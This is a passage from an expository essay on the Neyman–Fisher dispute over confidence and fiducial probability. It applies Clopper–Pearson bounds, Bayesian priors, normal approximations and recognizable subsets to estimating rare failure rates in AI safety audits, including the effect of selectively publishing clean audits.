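The collection includes the true θ exactly when the observed count falls inside the range for the true θ. The auditor chose that range to contain the count at least 95% of the time, so the coverage is at least 95%. The proof doesn't depend on how common the different values of θ are. Neyman also required, among other conditions, that every possible sample leave at least one value of θ in the collection. In a worked example, he rejected one set of ranges because some samples would have left none.

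### The practical statistician's three steps

Neyman reduced the use of the theory to three steps. The statistician performs the experiment, calculates the limits from the results, and then states, without attaching a probability, that the true value lies between them. An auditor following these steps would state that θ is at most 0.0998%.

The justification is the law of large numbers. If each application of the steps has a 99% chance of producing a true statement, about 99% of the statements will be true in the long run. Neyman stressed that this holds even when a statistician deals with "a thousand problems of estimation", each with a different unknown and a different kind of data.

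The confidence level holds across different audits, which answers the common complaint that nobody repeats the same audit thousands of times. An auditor may test a chatbot in January, a document classifier in March and a coding assistant in June, with samples of different sizes. If she computes a 95% upper bound each time, she can expect at least 950 of 1,000 such bounds to be at or above the true failure rate of the system tested. The guarantee requires the model of independent trials to hold in every audit, as Neyman noted in a footnote about the assumed probability law. It applies to all 1,000 bounds together, including those from audits that found failures.

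Neyman then considered a statistician who has drawn a sample and computed limits of 1 and 2. He asked whether we can say that the true value lies between 1 and 2 with a probability of 99%. "The answer is obviously in the negative", he wrote, because the true value is a constant, so the probability that it lies between those limits can only be zero or one.

Neyman explained the difference by comparing the statistician who designs the rule to the bank that runs a game of chance. The bank cannot control what gamblers bet on, just as the statistician cannot control θ, but a well-designed game gives the bank the same chance of winning whatever they choose. A win for the bank corresponds to a true statement by the statistician. On a roulette wheel with 37 numbers, a gambler who bets on a single number loses to the bank 36 times in 37, or about 97.3% of the time, whichever number it is.

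Now the ball stops on 1. Neyman pointed out that the owner can't infer from this how the gamblers have bet. The owner has lost to everyone who backed 1 and beaten everyone else, but he can't calculate the size of each group from the 97.3%. If half the customers always back 1, he has lost to half of them on this spin. He could work out that share only if he knew the customers' betting habits, and in an audit the equivalent knowledge is a prior for θ.

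### Fisher's substitution

Four years later, Neyman openly attacked the fiducial argument in *Fiducial Argument and the Theory of Confidence Intervals* (1941), where he questioned whether a probability that holds before the observations still holds for the values actually observed. Zabell calls this article the one major exception to a feud that Neyman and Fisher at first conducted mostly out of print. Fisher did not reply to it. Neyman reprinted it in his 1952 lectures because he still met the same misconceptions. He also noted with some satisfaction that an eminent author had dropped a large section on fiducial distributions from his textbooks and now wrote about confidence intervals.

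Fisher hit back in 1955. He pointed to a formula for the mean μ of a normal distribution, in which x̄ is the sample average, s its estimated standard error and t a number from Student's table:

Pr(x̄ − ts < μ < x̄ + ts) = 95%

Neyman accepted this as proven. Fisher then supposed that the data had given actual values for x̄ and s, and put them in:

Pr(92.99 < μ < 93.01) = 95%

Neyman denied that this line was valid. To Fisher, that was like accepting that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, then refusing to conclude that Socrates is mortal.

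Neyman answered in 1956 that only the kind of object a formula is about can be substituted into it. AB = BA is true for all numbers, but it can fail if A and B are matrices, which are tables of numbers with their own rule for multiplication. Similarly, the proof of Fisher's first line assumes that x̄ and s are random variables with a particular distribution, and the number 92.99 has no such distribution. The statistician David Blackwell suggested that Neyman explain this with very simple examples. If someone is about to toss two fair coins, the probability that the number of heads equals 1 is one half. If both coins then land heads, substituting the observed number into that true statement produces the false statement that 2 equals 1 with probability one half.

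The coin example shows that substitution can fail, but it doesn't quite match Fisher's case, as two readers objected under *Deconstructing the Fisher-Neyman conflict wearing fiducial glasses*, a post on Mayo's blog. Everyone can see that 2 is not 1, but Fisher's second line contains an unknown μ, so nobody can see whether it is true, and a probability of 95% doesn't look silly.

Suppose someone writes a whole number θ on a card, rolls a fair die out of sight, and announces only the sum of the two numbers. A listener subtracts 2 from the sum and states that θ is at most the result. This statement is false only when the die shows 1, so it is true with probability 5/6 whatever number is on the card. Now suppose the announced sum is 10. Fisher's substitution gives a probability of 5/6 that θ is at most 8, which sounds reasonable because the listener seems to have learned nothing about the die.

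But suppose the listener also knows that the number on the card is even. A total of 10 then means that the die shows an even number, so it cannot show 1, and θ is certainly at most 8. If the total had been 11, the die would have shown 1, 3 or 5. For any even θ, the listener's rule succeeds in all rolls that give an even total but in only two-thirds of those that give an odd total. Even and odd totals are equally common, so the overall success rate is still 5/6 and the original statement is still true, but 5/6 is not the right probability once the listener has heard the total.

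This is hard to reconcile with the charge that Neyman had violated deductive logic. A valid deduction stays valid when someone adds a premise, so Socrates remains mortal whatever else we learn about him. But the 5/6 no longer holds once we learn that the number is even, so the step from the formula to the particular case must be something other than plain substitution. Frank Yates, one of Fisher's closest allies, had admitted this in 1939, in a passage that Neyman quoted. Yates wrote that the fiducial approach introduced a new concept which "cannot be deduced by the rules of logic from already accepted methods".

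In 1956, only a year after his attack on Neyman, Fisher wrote that the use of the probability for one particular experiment had been disputed and "deserves to be examined", a concession Zabell finds remarkable. By then Fisher required the assessor to know nothing about the parameter beforehand, which would exclude the listener who knows that the number is even. Neyman's examples show that logic alone doesn't produce the 5/6, but they leave open whether 5/6 would be a sensible degree of belief for a listener without that knowledge.

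### What should the official believe?

Neyman's statement that the probability of the system meeting the limit is either zero or one does little to help an official who has to approve or reject that system. She learns nothing from it that she didn't know before the audit. The statement is correct under his definition of probability, but it would be equally correct if the auditors had tested three cases instead of 3,000.

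People also often assign probabilities to settled facts. When a tossed coin has landed under someone's hand, the share of heads in that set of one toss is either zero or one, yet almost everyone would accept an even bet on it. Philosophers ask how a frequency in a class can justify a degree of belief about one member, which they call the problem of the single case. Neyman's definition reasonably excludes this question from his theory, but the official still has to answer it.

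The audit is harder to interpret than the covered coin because she can see part of the outcome. She knows this audit was clean, so it belongs both to the class of all audits and to the smaller class of clean ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, the bound was right in about 99% of all audits and 78% of the clean ones. Neyman's theory guarantees that the bound is right in at least 95% of all audits, but it gives no figure for the clean ones.

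Neyman focused on how to act rather than what to believe. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) recalls that he coined the term "inductive behavior" for adjusting our actions to observations, in contrast to Fisher's "inductive reasoning". What counts as success, and how to measure it, is subjective and outside mathematics, but finding the rule of action that achieves the most success is a mathematical problem.

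This works rather well for a regulator. If she approves every system that passes 3,000 cases without a failure, a system with a θ above 0.1% has less than a 5% chance of approval, whether such systems are common or rare. She can decide whether 5% is low enough by weighing the harm a bad system does against the cost of longer tests, and she never has to form an opinion about any particular system.

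Fisher thought that this misdescribed research. In 1955 he wrote that Neyman had reinterpreted tests meant to improve scientific knowledge as an "acceptance procedure", like a factory's scheme for accepting or rejecting batches of goods. He also dismissed Neyman's denial of inductive reasoning as "a verbal preference". Even Egon Pearson, who had developed the theory of tests with Neyman, wrote that inductive behaviour was Neyman's field rather than his own. Fisher's complaint may be fair for a scientist who wants to know whether a theory is true. It has less force for a safety audit, because the purpose of an audit is to accept or reject systems. The owner of a single system is closer to Fisher's scientist, because he plans to make one decision, and a low error rate across other people's systems gives him only an indirect reason for confidence in his own.

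Deborah Mayo, the philosopher who writes Error Statistics, agrees with Neyman that the probability belongs to the method and that moving it onto the computed limits is a fallacy. But she tries to give a more direct reason for relying on a particular interval. In a comment under Neyman's 1956 note, she argues that the method's error probabilities provide the warrant for the inference just made, and that this is more than "mere long run coverage" in future use. In her view, data support a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, which is one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were.

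If θ were above 0.0998%, the audit's 3,000 cases would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%. They produced none, so the claim that θ is at most 0.0998% has passed a test that it would very probably have failed if it were false. The claim that θ is at most 0.05% has passed a weaker test, because the chance of at least one failure at that rate is only 78%. The claim that θ is at most 0.2% has passed a more severe one, because the chance at that rate is 99.75%.

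This lets the official say something about this particular system, and it explains why 3,000 cases are better than three, which "zero or one" does not. It still doesn't tell her how probable it is that the system meets the limit. Among the 1,000 systems, all the clean audits tested that claim equally severely, whether or not the system met the limit. Mayo would not consider this a defect, because she distinguishes how well a test has probed a claim from how probable the claim is.

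The percentages are also easy to misread, because a list that pairs 0.05% with 78%, 0.0998% with 95% and 0.2% with 99.75% looks like a probability distribution for θ. It has the same form as the one Fisher derived for the radius of the city. Mayo told one of her readers that speaking of the probability of an inference in this way is still an equivocal use of the word. She added that Cox did not allow probability calculations with such figures, though she was not sure whether they were allowed in special cases.

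## Does the fiducial argument work for counts of failures, and when does it agree with Bayes?

The severity figures for the clean audit resemble a fiducial distribution for θ, but Fisher's argument needs a continuous statistic, and an audit produces a whole number of failures. For counts, he accepted an inequality, which more than one distribution can satisfy. The choice of distribution affects which prior the result agrees with.

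### Why a count does not give a pivot

In the parachute example, E = F(T,θ) was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the size of the city. The corresponding quantity for an audit is F(x,θ), the probability of x failures or fewer when the failure rate is θ. If θ is 0.05%, F is 22% for an audit with no failures, 56% for one failure, and higher for more. It is never below 5%, whereas a pivot of Fisher's kind would be below 5% in one audit out of 20. If θ is 0.15%, F is 1.1% for no failures and 6.1% for one, so it is below 5% in 1.1% of audits. F is therefore not a pivot, because its distribution changes with θ.

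Half of Fisher's argument still holds for counts. Whatever the value of θ, F is at or below 5% in at most 5% of audits. This is enough to guarantee an upper bound's coverage, as with Neyman's ranges. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on using language models as judges, proves it in a few lines.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, published charts for finding limits for a proportion and planning sample sizes. Their title treats Neyman's "confidence" and Fisher's "fiducial" as interchangeable, but they defined the percentage attached to the limits as the share of repeated samples in which the limits contain the true proportion.

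For x failures in n tests, the 95% upper bound is the value of θ at which x or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σ C(n,k) θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) = 0.05, summing over k = 0, 1, …, x

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests fail. For a clean audit only the first term remains, which gives the familiar 0.0998%. For one failure in 3,000 tests there are two terms:

(1 − θ)^3000 + 3000 θ (1 − θ)^2999 = 0.05

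The solution is a failure rate of 0.158%. At that rate, the chance of no failures is 0.9% and the chance of exactly one is 4.1%. With two failures, the equation has a third term and the bound rises to 0.210%.

Statistical software often calculates a two-sided 95% interval instead, which allows 2.5% for error on each side. In a clean audit, its upper limit is 0.123%. That limit is a 97.5% upper bound, so an auditor who reports it as a 95% upper bound understates its confidence level.

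Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives the standard shortcut for solving the sum, which uses the Beta distributions. These are a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, and the density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1).

Suppose each test case comes with a random number between 0 and 1, and the system fails the case if the number is below θ. Each case then fails with probability θ, as the model requires. There are x or fewer failures exactly when the (x+1)th smallest of the n random numbers is at least θ. That number has a Beta(x+1, n−x) distribution, so F(x,θ) is the probability that it is above θ. The upper bound is therefore the 95% quantile of Beta(x+1, n−x), the value with 95% of the distribution below it.

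Fisher's formula for a fiducial density, −∂F/∂θ, gives the density of this same Beta distribution, which for a clean audit is 3000 (1 − θ)^2999. So an auditor can write down a fiducial distribution for a count, but she can also get a second one from the lower confidence limits. These limits come from the probability of x or *more* failures, and when x is at least 1 they are quantiles of Beta(x, n−x+1).

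With one failure in 3,000 tests, the distribution from the upper limits gives an 80% probability that θ is at most 0.1%, while the distribution from the lower limits gives 95%. The difference of 15 percentage points is the chance of exactly one failure when θ is 0.1%. A continuous statistic has no such gap, because the chance of any exact value is zero. Here, Fisher's argument can at most place the probability between 80% and 95%. Arthur Dempster later built a theory on such pairs of distributions.

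### How coverage varies with θ

The actual coverage of the Clopper–Pearson bound rises and falls as θ changes:

| True failure rate θ | Failure counts that give too low a bound | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | none | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 95.0% |
| 0.15% | 0 | 98.9% |
| 0.159% | 0 and 1 | 95.1% |
| 0.2% | 0 and 1 | 98.3% |
| 0.21% | 0, 1 and 2 | 95.0% |

Coverage drops to slightly over 95% when θ is just above 0.0998%, then climbs as θ rises and clean audits become rarer. It drops again when θ passes 0.158%, because the bound from an audit with one failure is then also too low. *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) calls this pattern the "oscillation signature" and explains that every non-random method for counts has it.

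Many statisticians consider the Clopper–Pearson method too conservative, because its coverage is usually higher than it needs to be. Thulin calculates that in large samples its upper bound is on average about 1/(2n) higher than good approximate bounds, which is 0.017 percentage points for 3,000 tests. He also notes that some regulators insist on exact methods, because the coverage of approximate ones can fall below the stated level for some values of θ. An auditor doesn't know θ, so she cannot tell whether her system has one of those values.

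### Can the inequality be removed?

At the 1934 meeting, Fisher asked whether exact probability statements about counts were impossible, and if so, whether Neyman's inequality was the closest statement possible from the data. Neyman published an answer in 1935 that Zabell describes as "largely negative".

No fixed rule can have exactly 95% coverage for every θ. A system with a tiny failure rate gets through almost every audit without a failure, so coverage depends almost entirely on the bound the rule gives after a clean audit. If that bound is above zero, it is almost always high enough, and coverage is close to 100%. If it is zero, it is almost always too low, and coverage is close to zero.

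Also, no fixed rule with at least 95% coverage can give a clean audit of 3,000 cases a bound below 0.0998%. Suppose a rule gave 0.09%. A system with a θ of 0.095% has a 5.8% chance of a clean audit, and the bound would be too low whenever that happened, so coverage at that θ would be at most 94.2%.

Two-sided intervals leave more room for improvement. According to Thulin, when the shortest exact intervals are used, the 90% interval can extend outside the 95% interval calculated from the same data. These are valid confidence intervals, but they can't be read as central ranges of a single probability distribution for θ.

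In 1950 the statistician W. L. Stevens obtained exact coverage by adding chance to the rule. After the test, the auditor draws a random number V between 0 and 1 and solves a modified equation for θ:

P(fewer than x failures) + V × P(exactly x failures) = 0.05

For a clean audit, this becomes V (1 − θ)^3000 = 0.05. If V is 1, the bound is the usual 0.0998%. It falls to 0.077% if V is 0.5, to 0.023% if V is 0.1, and to zero if V is 0.05 or less.

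This rule has exactly 95% coverage for every θ above zero. If θ is 0.05%, for example, 22.3% of audits are clean, and the bound is too low in those where V is below 0.224, which make up 5% of all audits. At the true θ, the left side of the equation is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so it is a pivot, and the two fiducial distributions are the same.

A regulator would be unlikely to accept such a bound, though. Two auditors with identical results would report different numbers, and after one clean audit in 20, the auditor would conclude "with 95% confidence" that the system never fails. The 95% is correct as the rule's success rate, but it makes no sense as a probability about the system, because an auditor who drew V = 0.03 has learned nothing from it about how often the system fails.

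### The normal approximation

Many evaluations avoid these difficulties by using the formula in introductory textbooks. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of a large number of independent results has an approximately normal distribution. If p is the observed share of failures, the two-sided 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

and a one-sided upper bound replaces ± 1.96 with + 1.645. In a clean audit p is zero, so the square root is also zero and the interval has no width. The formula estimates how much results vary from the variation in the sample, and a sample without failures has none. It therefore gives an upper bound of 0%, whether the auditors tested 3,000 cases or three.

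The approximate bound is still too low when an audit finds one failure. For one failure in 3,000 tests it is 0.088%, which is lower than the exact bound for no failures. If the true failure rate θ is 0.01%, 74% of 3,000-test audits find no failures and give an approximate bound of zero, so a bound labelled 95% is at least as high as θ in only 26% of audits.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula under conditions typical of language-model benchmarks. They drew 100 values of a model's true accuracy, spread evenly between 0 and 100%. For each value, they simulated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They ran this experiment of 80,000 simulated evaluations, then repeated it five times. They calculated intervals for each evaluation by several methods and checked how often each method's intervals contained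 the true accuracy.

With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with fewer questions. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates variation by repeatedly resampling the data, also had less than 95% coverage. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to 95%. So did the Wilson interval, which improves on the normal approximation by calculating the expected variation at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed accuracy. The Clopper–Pearson interval had more than 95% coverage. On a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some of the approximate intervals had zero width and others extended outside the range from 0 to 100%.

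The 92.5% understates the danger for a safety audit because it is an average over accuracies of every size, and only about one in 1,000 of the simulated models would have had a failure rate below 0.1%. The simulation also favored the Bayesian intervals, because it drew the accuracies from the same prior that these intervals assume, which guarantees that their average coverage is exactly right. Bowyer and colleagues also checked other distributions and some fixed accuracies. When the prior didn't match, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples and improved with more data. But the highest fixed accuracy they tried was 95%, which is a failure rate of 5%, far above one in 1,000.

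They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals as the default, which seems sensible for estimating accuracy from a small benchmark but is riskier for an upper bound on rare failures. Thulin leaves the one-sided Wilson bound out of his comparison because it performs very poorly. In the clean audit, that bound is 0.090%, and its coverage drops to about 93% when θ is just above that value.

### The priors that match the bound

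Beta distributions simplify Bayesian calculations with counts. If the prior is Beta(*a*, *b*) and the system fails *x* of *n* tests, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*). The prior therefore has the same effect as adding *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary passes to the test results.

The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is a quantile of Beta(x+1, n−x), so it equals a credible bound under the prior Beta(1, 0), with one imaginary failure and no imaginary passes. The density of this prior is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), which grows without limit as θ approaches 100%. The area under it is infinite, so the prior is improper, meaning it isn't a probability distribution. The posterior is still proper as long as the system passes at least one test.

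The lower limit corresponds to the opposite prior, Beta(0, 1), which is concentrated near a failure rate of zero. Reading both ends of a Clopper–Pearson interval as Bayesian statements therefore requires two different priors, one favouring a system that always fails for the upper limit and one favouring a system that never fails for the lower. Bowyer and colleagues cite a similar result by Altham from 1969 about Fisher's exact test for comparing two proportions. The test matches a Bayesian analysis whose prior favours perfect performance for one model and the worst possible performance for the other, which helps explain why its intervals are so wide.

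A uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), which has one more imaginary pass than Beta(1, 0). The confidence bound from 3,000 tests is therefore exactly the uniform-prior credible bound from 2,999 tests with the same number of failures. Thulin describes the Clopper–Pearson interval as essentially the uniform-prior interval with the prior information removed. One pass in 3,000 makes almost no difference, but replacing one imaginary failure with half of one does, as the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), shows:

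| Failures in 3,000 tests | Clopper–Pearson | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0998% | 0.0998% | 0.064% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.158% | 0.158% | 0.130% | 0.088% |
| 2 | 0.210% | 0.210% | 0.184% | 0.144% |

The choice of bound can decide whether a system passes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts for provoking harmful output, the largest with 2,100 prompts. If a model produces no harmful output on those 2,100 prompts, its 95% upper confidence bound is 0.14%, which is above a limit of 0.1%. With the Jeffreys prior, the 95% credible bound from the same result is 0.091%, so the model meets the limit. An auditor using the Jeffreys prior needs about 1,920 cases without a failure to claim a failure rate of at most 0.1%, compared with 2,995 for the confidence bound.

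The Jeffreys bound has good coverage on average, which is why statisticians often recommend it. But if θ is just above 0.064%, there is a 14.7% chance that the audit is clean and the bound falls below θ, so coverage is only 85%. *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* treats the uniform and Jeffreys priors as interchangeable for its purposes. That is reasonable when a sample contains plenty of both outcomes, but not when an audit may find no failures.

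### Lindley's theorem

In 1958 the statistician Dennis Lindley worked out when a fiducial distribution for a single parameter is also the posterior from some prior. His result, as Dawid gives it, applies to continuous statistics that meet Fisher's conditions. The two distributions agree only if the model has location form, possibly after a change of scale. In a location model, the statistic equals the parameter plus an error whose distribution doesn't depend on the parameter. For example, a weighing scale might have the same spread of errors for light and heavy objects.

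The reason is short enough to give here. The fiducial density is −∂F/∂θ. The ordinary density of the statistic at its observed value t is ∂F/∂t, so the posterior density under a prior π(θ) is π(θ) ∂F/∂t divided by some number m(t) that makes the total equal one. If the two densities are equal for all t and θ, then

(−∂F/∂θ) / (∂F/∂t) = π(θ) / m(t)

The right side is a function of θ alone divided by a function of t alone. We can therefore re-express the parameter as v, which grows at rate π(θ) as θ increases, and the statistic as u, which grows at rate m(t) as t increases. Raising u and v by the same amount then leaves F unchanged, so F depends only on u − v. This is location form, and the matching prior is uniform in v.

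The parachute example passes this test. F is T²/θ², which depends only on log T − log θ, so the model has location form on a logarithmic scale. Fisher's distribution for the radius is the posterior under a prior that is uniform in log θ. This prior gives a radius between 1,000 and 10,000 kilometres as much weight as one between 1 and 10. A traveller who believes the fiducial probabilities is reasoning as if he held that prior, although he never wrote it down and would probably reject it if he saw it.

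Fisher's published example of 1930, the correlation coefficient, fails the test because it does not reduce to location form. No prior for the true correlation ρ gives a posterior that matches Fisher's fiducial distribution for every sample correlation r. This disagreement became awkward once Fisher wanted fiducial probability to apply to the one sample in hand, as a posterior does.

The theorem also bears on the disputed assumption that the data are uninformative about the pivot. According to Dawid, the philosopher Ian Hacking tried to make this assumption precise in 1965. Hacking required the likelihood, rewritten in terms of the data and the pivot, to have the same shape whatever the data. For a single parameter, this again holds only in models that reduce to location form. So the models where Hacking's condition supports the assumption are the ones where a uniform prior gives the same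 answer as the fiducial argument.

Lindley's theorem doesn't cover counts because they aren't continuous. In an audit, the distribution from the upper limits is a Bayesian posterior unless every trial fails. The distribution from the lower limits is also a posterior if at least one trial fails, but it needs a different prior.

### What the agreement justifies

*RubricWorld* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson bounds to decide whether to accept changes to an AI grader's instructions, and warns that the Beta quantile is used to compute the bound and is "not a prior distribution". *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) proposes auditing an AI-text detector on at least 2,995 human-written documents to show that it falsely flags fewer than one in 1,000. The paper also notes that the bound gives no posterior probability for the false-alert rate.

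These warnings are correct, but the agreement is still useful to someone willing to state a prior. Suppose an assessor's prior density never rises as θ increases, so she considers no failure rate more plausible than a lower one. Her prior puts relatively more weight on low rates than Beta(1, 0) does, so after the clean audit her posterior probability that θ is at most 0.0998% is at least 95%. She doesn't need to specify her prior any further to reach this conclusion.

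The uniform prior is the borderline case, and it is a strange belief to hold about a system that is nearly ready for release. It gives only a 0.1% chance, before any testing, that the system fails on at most 0.1% of uses. An assessor with a better opinion of the system may well have a posterior probability above 95% that it meets the limit. But the condition can fail. In the earlier example with 1,000 systems, most had the higher of the two failure rates, and the probability that a system with a clean audit met the limit was only 78%. To defend a prior that meets the condition, an auditor needs evidence about the system beyond the test results.

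The agreement also depends on how the auditors decided when to stop. Suppose they find one failure, on the 3,000th case. If they had planned to test 3,000 cases, the upper confidence bound is 0.158%. If they had planned to continue until the first failure, other results become possible, and the bound is the θ at which a wait of at least 3,000 cases has a 5% chance:

(1 − θ)^2999 = 0.05

The solution is 0.0998%, even though the system passed and failed the same cases. With a uniform prior, the credible bound is 0.158% under both plans, because the probability of this sequence of results is θ(1 − θ)^2999 either way. To reproduce the confidence bounds, the prior would have to change from Beta(1, 0) to Beta(0, 0) when the auditors changed their plan. A confidence bound has to take the plan into account because the plan affects how often the rule succeeds, but the plan is not evidence about the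 system's failure rate.

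## What goes wrong when the 95% is attached to one audited system?

Every clean audit, with no failures in 3,000 cases, gives the same 95% upper bound of 0.0998% on the failure rate θ. The claim that the system fails on at most 0.1% of uses is therefore true after every clean audit of a system with a θ of 0.05%, and false after every clean audit of one with a θ of 0.12%. An official who takes the 95% to be the probability that this claim is true of the audited system would expect it to be true after about 95% of clean audits, rather than after all or none of them.

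The 95% holds only when we also count the audits that found failures. For a system with a θ of 0.12%, those make up 97.3% of audits, and each gives a bound of 0.158% or more. Coverage is therefore 97.3%, above the stated 95%, but all of it comes from audits that found failures. The official's audit found none, and when an audit of a system with this θ finds none, its bound is always below θ.

A better rule would not help. If a rule reports any bound below 100% after a clean audit, that bound is wrong every time for a system whose θ is above it. A rule that is right in at least 95% of clean audits for every value of θ would therefore have to report 100%.

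### How the mix of systems changes the answer

Across many systems, as in the earlier example of 1,000, the share of clean audits with a correct bound depends on how common good and bad systems are. Suppose auditors test systems of two kinds, one with a θ of 0.01% and the other with a θ of 0.12%. The better kind passes 3,000 cases without a failure 74.1% of the time, and the worse kind 2.73% of the time. For every 1,000 audits, the results are:

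| Share of systems with θ = 0.12% | Clean audits, better kind | Clean audits, worse kind | Clean audits with too low a bound | All audits with too low a bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 370 | 14 | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 74 | 25 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 7 | 27 | 78% | 2.7% |

The last column never reaches 5%, so the rule works as stated in all three cases. But the probability that a system with a clean audit breaks the 0.1% limit ranges from 3.5% to 78%, and the audit report would be identical each time. In the bottom row, only ten of the 1,000 systems are of the better kind. Each of the 990 bad systems has only a small chance of passing, but together they produce more clean audits than the ten good ones.

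If there are equal numbers of each kind, an official who assumes a 5% risk is instead slightly too pessimistic. In this example, the 95% is too high only if the worse kind makes up more than about 59% of the systems.

An official who doesn't know the mix can still calculate the maximum share of clean audits whose bound is too low, if she knows how many audits were clean. In the long run, at most 5% of all audits give a bound that is too low, so the maximum is 5% divided by the share of audits that are clean. On this calculation, a clean result is least reassuring in a field where few audits are clean. If half of all audits are clean, at most 10% of the clean ones have a bound that is too low. If one in ten is clean, the maximum is 50%, and if fewer than one in 20 is clean, the calculation gives no limit.

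### When companies publish only the clean audits

To use that limit, the official needs to know how many audits took place. She won't know this if companies publish only the audits their systems pass. If 90% of systems were of the worse kind, 1,000 audits would produce about 99 published reports, each giving a bound of 0.0998% "with 95% confidence", and a quarter of those bounds would be too low. In the 901 unpublished audits, every bound would be high enough.

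Neyman's guarantee applies to all 1,000 bounds together, not to a selection from them. Readers of the published reports therefore have no long-run success rate to rely on, even if every auditor worked honestly and calculated the bound correctly.

Selective publication deprives the official of evidence about the mix, but it doesn't make any particular system more dangerous. If she knew the mix, she would give a system with a clean audit a 75% probability of meeting the limit, whether or not the other 901 reports were public. All 1,000 reports would show her that nine systems in ten had failed at least once, and that most of those had failed several times, but the 99 published reports make the industry's record look perfect.

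The same thing can happen inside one company. Suppose it trains ten versions of a chatbot, each with a θ of 0.12%, audits all of them and releases one that passes. The chance that at least one passes is 24%, compared with 2.7% for a single version, and readers of the report on the released version can't tell that this happened unless it mentions the other nine. Retesting a single version until it passes raises the chance in much the same way. If auditors had to enter every audit in a public register before starting it, readers could see how many were run, though companies could still run informal tests first and submit only the versions that did well.

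### Fisher's recognizable subsets

An official can pick out clean audits as a group, and the rule's success rate in that group may differ from its stated level. Fisher made such groups central to his last defence of fiducial probability, in his 1956 book *Statistical Methods and Scientific Inference*. According to Zabell, Fisher now held that anyone who states a probability names a set of cases, asserts that the case in hand belongs to it, and asserts that nobody can recognize a subset in which the probability is different.

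In the earlier example of the card and the hidden die, the odd totals were such a subset for the listener who knew the number was even, so by Fisher's standard he could no longer use the 5/6.

Fisher thought there could be no recognizable subsets if the statistician used all the information in the sample and knew nothing about the parameter beforehand. He applied this to Student's t, where the average and the standard deviation contain everything the sample can tell about the mean. This argument was an advance on his earlier versions because it gave a reason for applying the probability to the sample in hand. If nothing distinguishes this sample from the others, their success rate seems the best guide to how likely this one is to succeed.

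But Fisher had no proof that the two conditions were enough. His friend George Barnard, who had read a draft, questioned the point in 1955. Fisher replied that it could "scarcely be disputed", but Barnard kept questioning it.

Robert Buehler and Alan Feddersen disproved it in 1963. They used the smallest possible case, two measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and unknown standard deviation σ. Student's 50% interval then runs from the lower measurement to the higher. It contains μ half of the time, because both measurements fall above μ 25% of the time and both fall below it 25% of the time.

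Buehler and Feddersen looked only at samples whose average x̄ is close to zero compared with their standard deviation s, meaning that |x̄|/s < c for a fixed cut-off c. *The Conditional Level of Student's t Test* (Brown, 1967) reports that, for one choice of c, they could show that the interval misses μ in fewer than 48.2% of these samples, and so contains it in more than 51.8%, whatever the values of μ and σ. Anyone can check whether a sample belongs to this set without knowing μ, so the set is a recognizable subset in the same case that Fisher had used as his illustration.

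Why this works is easiest to see when μ is zero. The interval then contains μ only if the average of the two measurements is less than half a gap from zero, where the gap is the distance between them. Suppose we keep only the samples whose average is within three-quarters of a gap of zero. We discard 37% of the samples, all with intervals that miss μ, so the share of intervals that contain μ rises from 50% to 80%. The improvement is smaller for some other values of μ, but it never disappears, which was the difficult part to prove. Brown extended the result to every confidence level and to larger samples.

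The difference between 50% and 51.8% is small and on the safe side, since the interval contains the true value more often than its label states. But a similar comparison also identifies samples for which the interval contains it less often. In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) pick any positive number as a cutoff and call a 95% interval narrow if the sample's standard deviation is at or below it, and wide otherwise. Narrow intervals contain μ less than 95% of the time and wide ones more, because a sample that happens to understate the spread gives an interval that is too short.

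Robinson proved in *Properties of Students t* (1976) that Student's t has no relevant subset in which the stated confidence is too high. A relevant subset, in Buehler's 1959 sense, is a set of cases in which the success rate differs from the stated confidence in the same direction, and by at least some fixed amount, whatever the true values are. Narrow intervals don't qualify, because their shortfall shrinks towards zero when σ is far below the chosen cutoff and almost every interval counts as narrow. Fisher's claim was false as he stated it, but a scientist who uses Student's t isn't exposed to a large hidden error of this kind.

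Robinson explains the idea in terms of bets. Suppose an official offers odds of 19 to 1 against each 95% bound being too low, and an opponent can choose which audits to bet on after seeing the results. If 90% of the systems are of the worse kind, the opponent can bet £1 against the bound after every clean audit and gain about £4 per bet on average. If only half are, the same bets lose an average of 29 pence each. The opponent therefore needs to know the mix to decide whether to bet. If there were a relevant subset in which the stated level is too high, the opponent could profit on average by betting on the audits in it, without knowing anything about the systems.

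Clean audits are therefore not a relevant subset in Buehler's sense, because the success rate among them is 100% for some systems and 0% for others. Audits with at least one failure come closer, because the Clopper–Pearson bound covers θ in more than 95% of them, whatever the value of θ. This is because leaving out the clean audits can only remove errors. The gain may be slight, since coverage among the remaining audits is 95.8% for θ just above 0.158% and 95.2% for θ just above 0.210%.

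Stevens's randomized bound does have a relevant subset, which consists of the clean audits where his rule gives a bound of zero. The subset is extreme because a bound of zero is wrong for every system that can fail.

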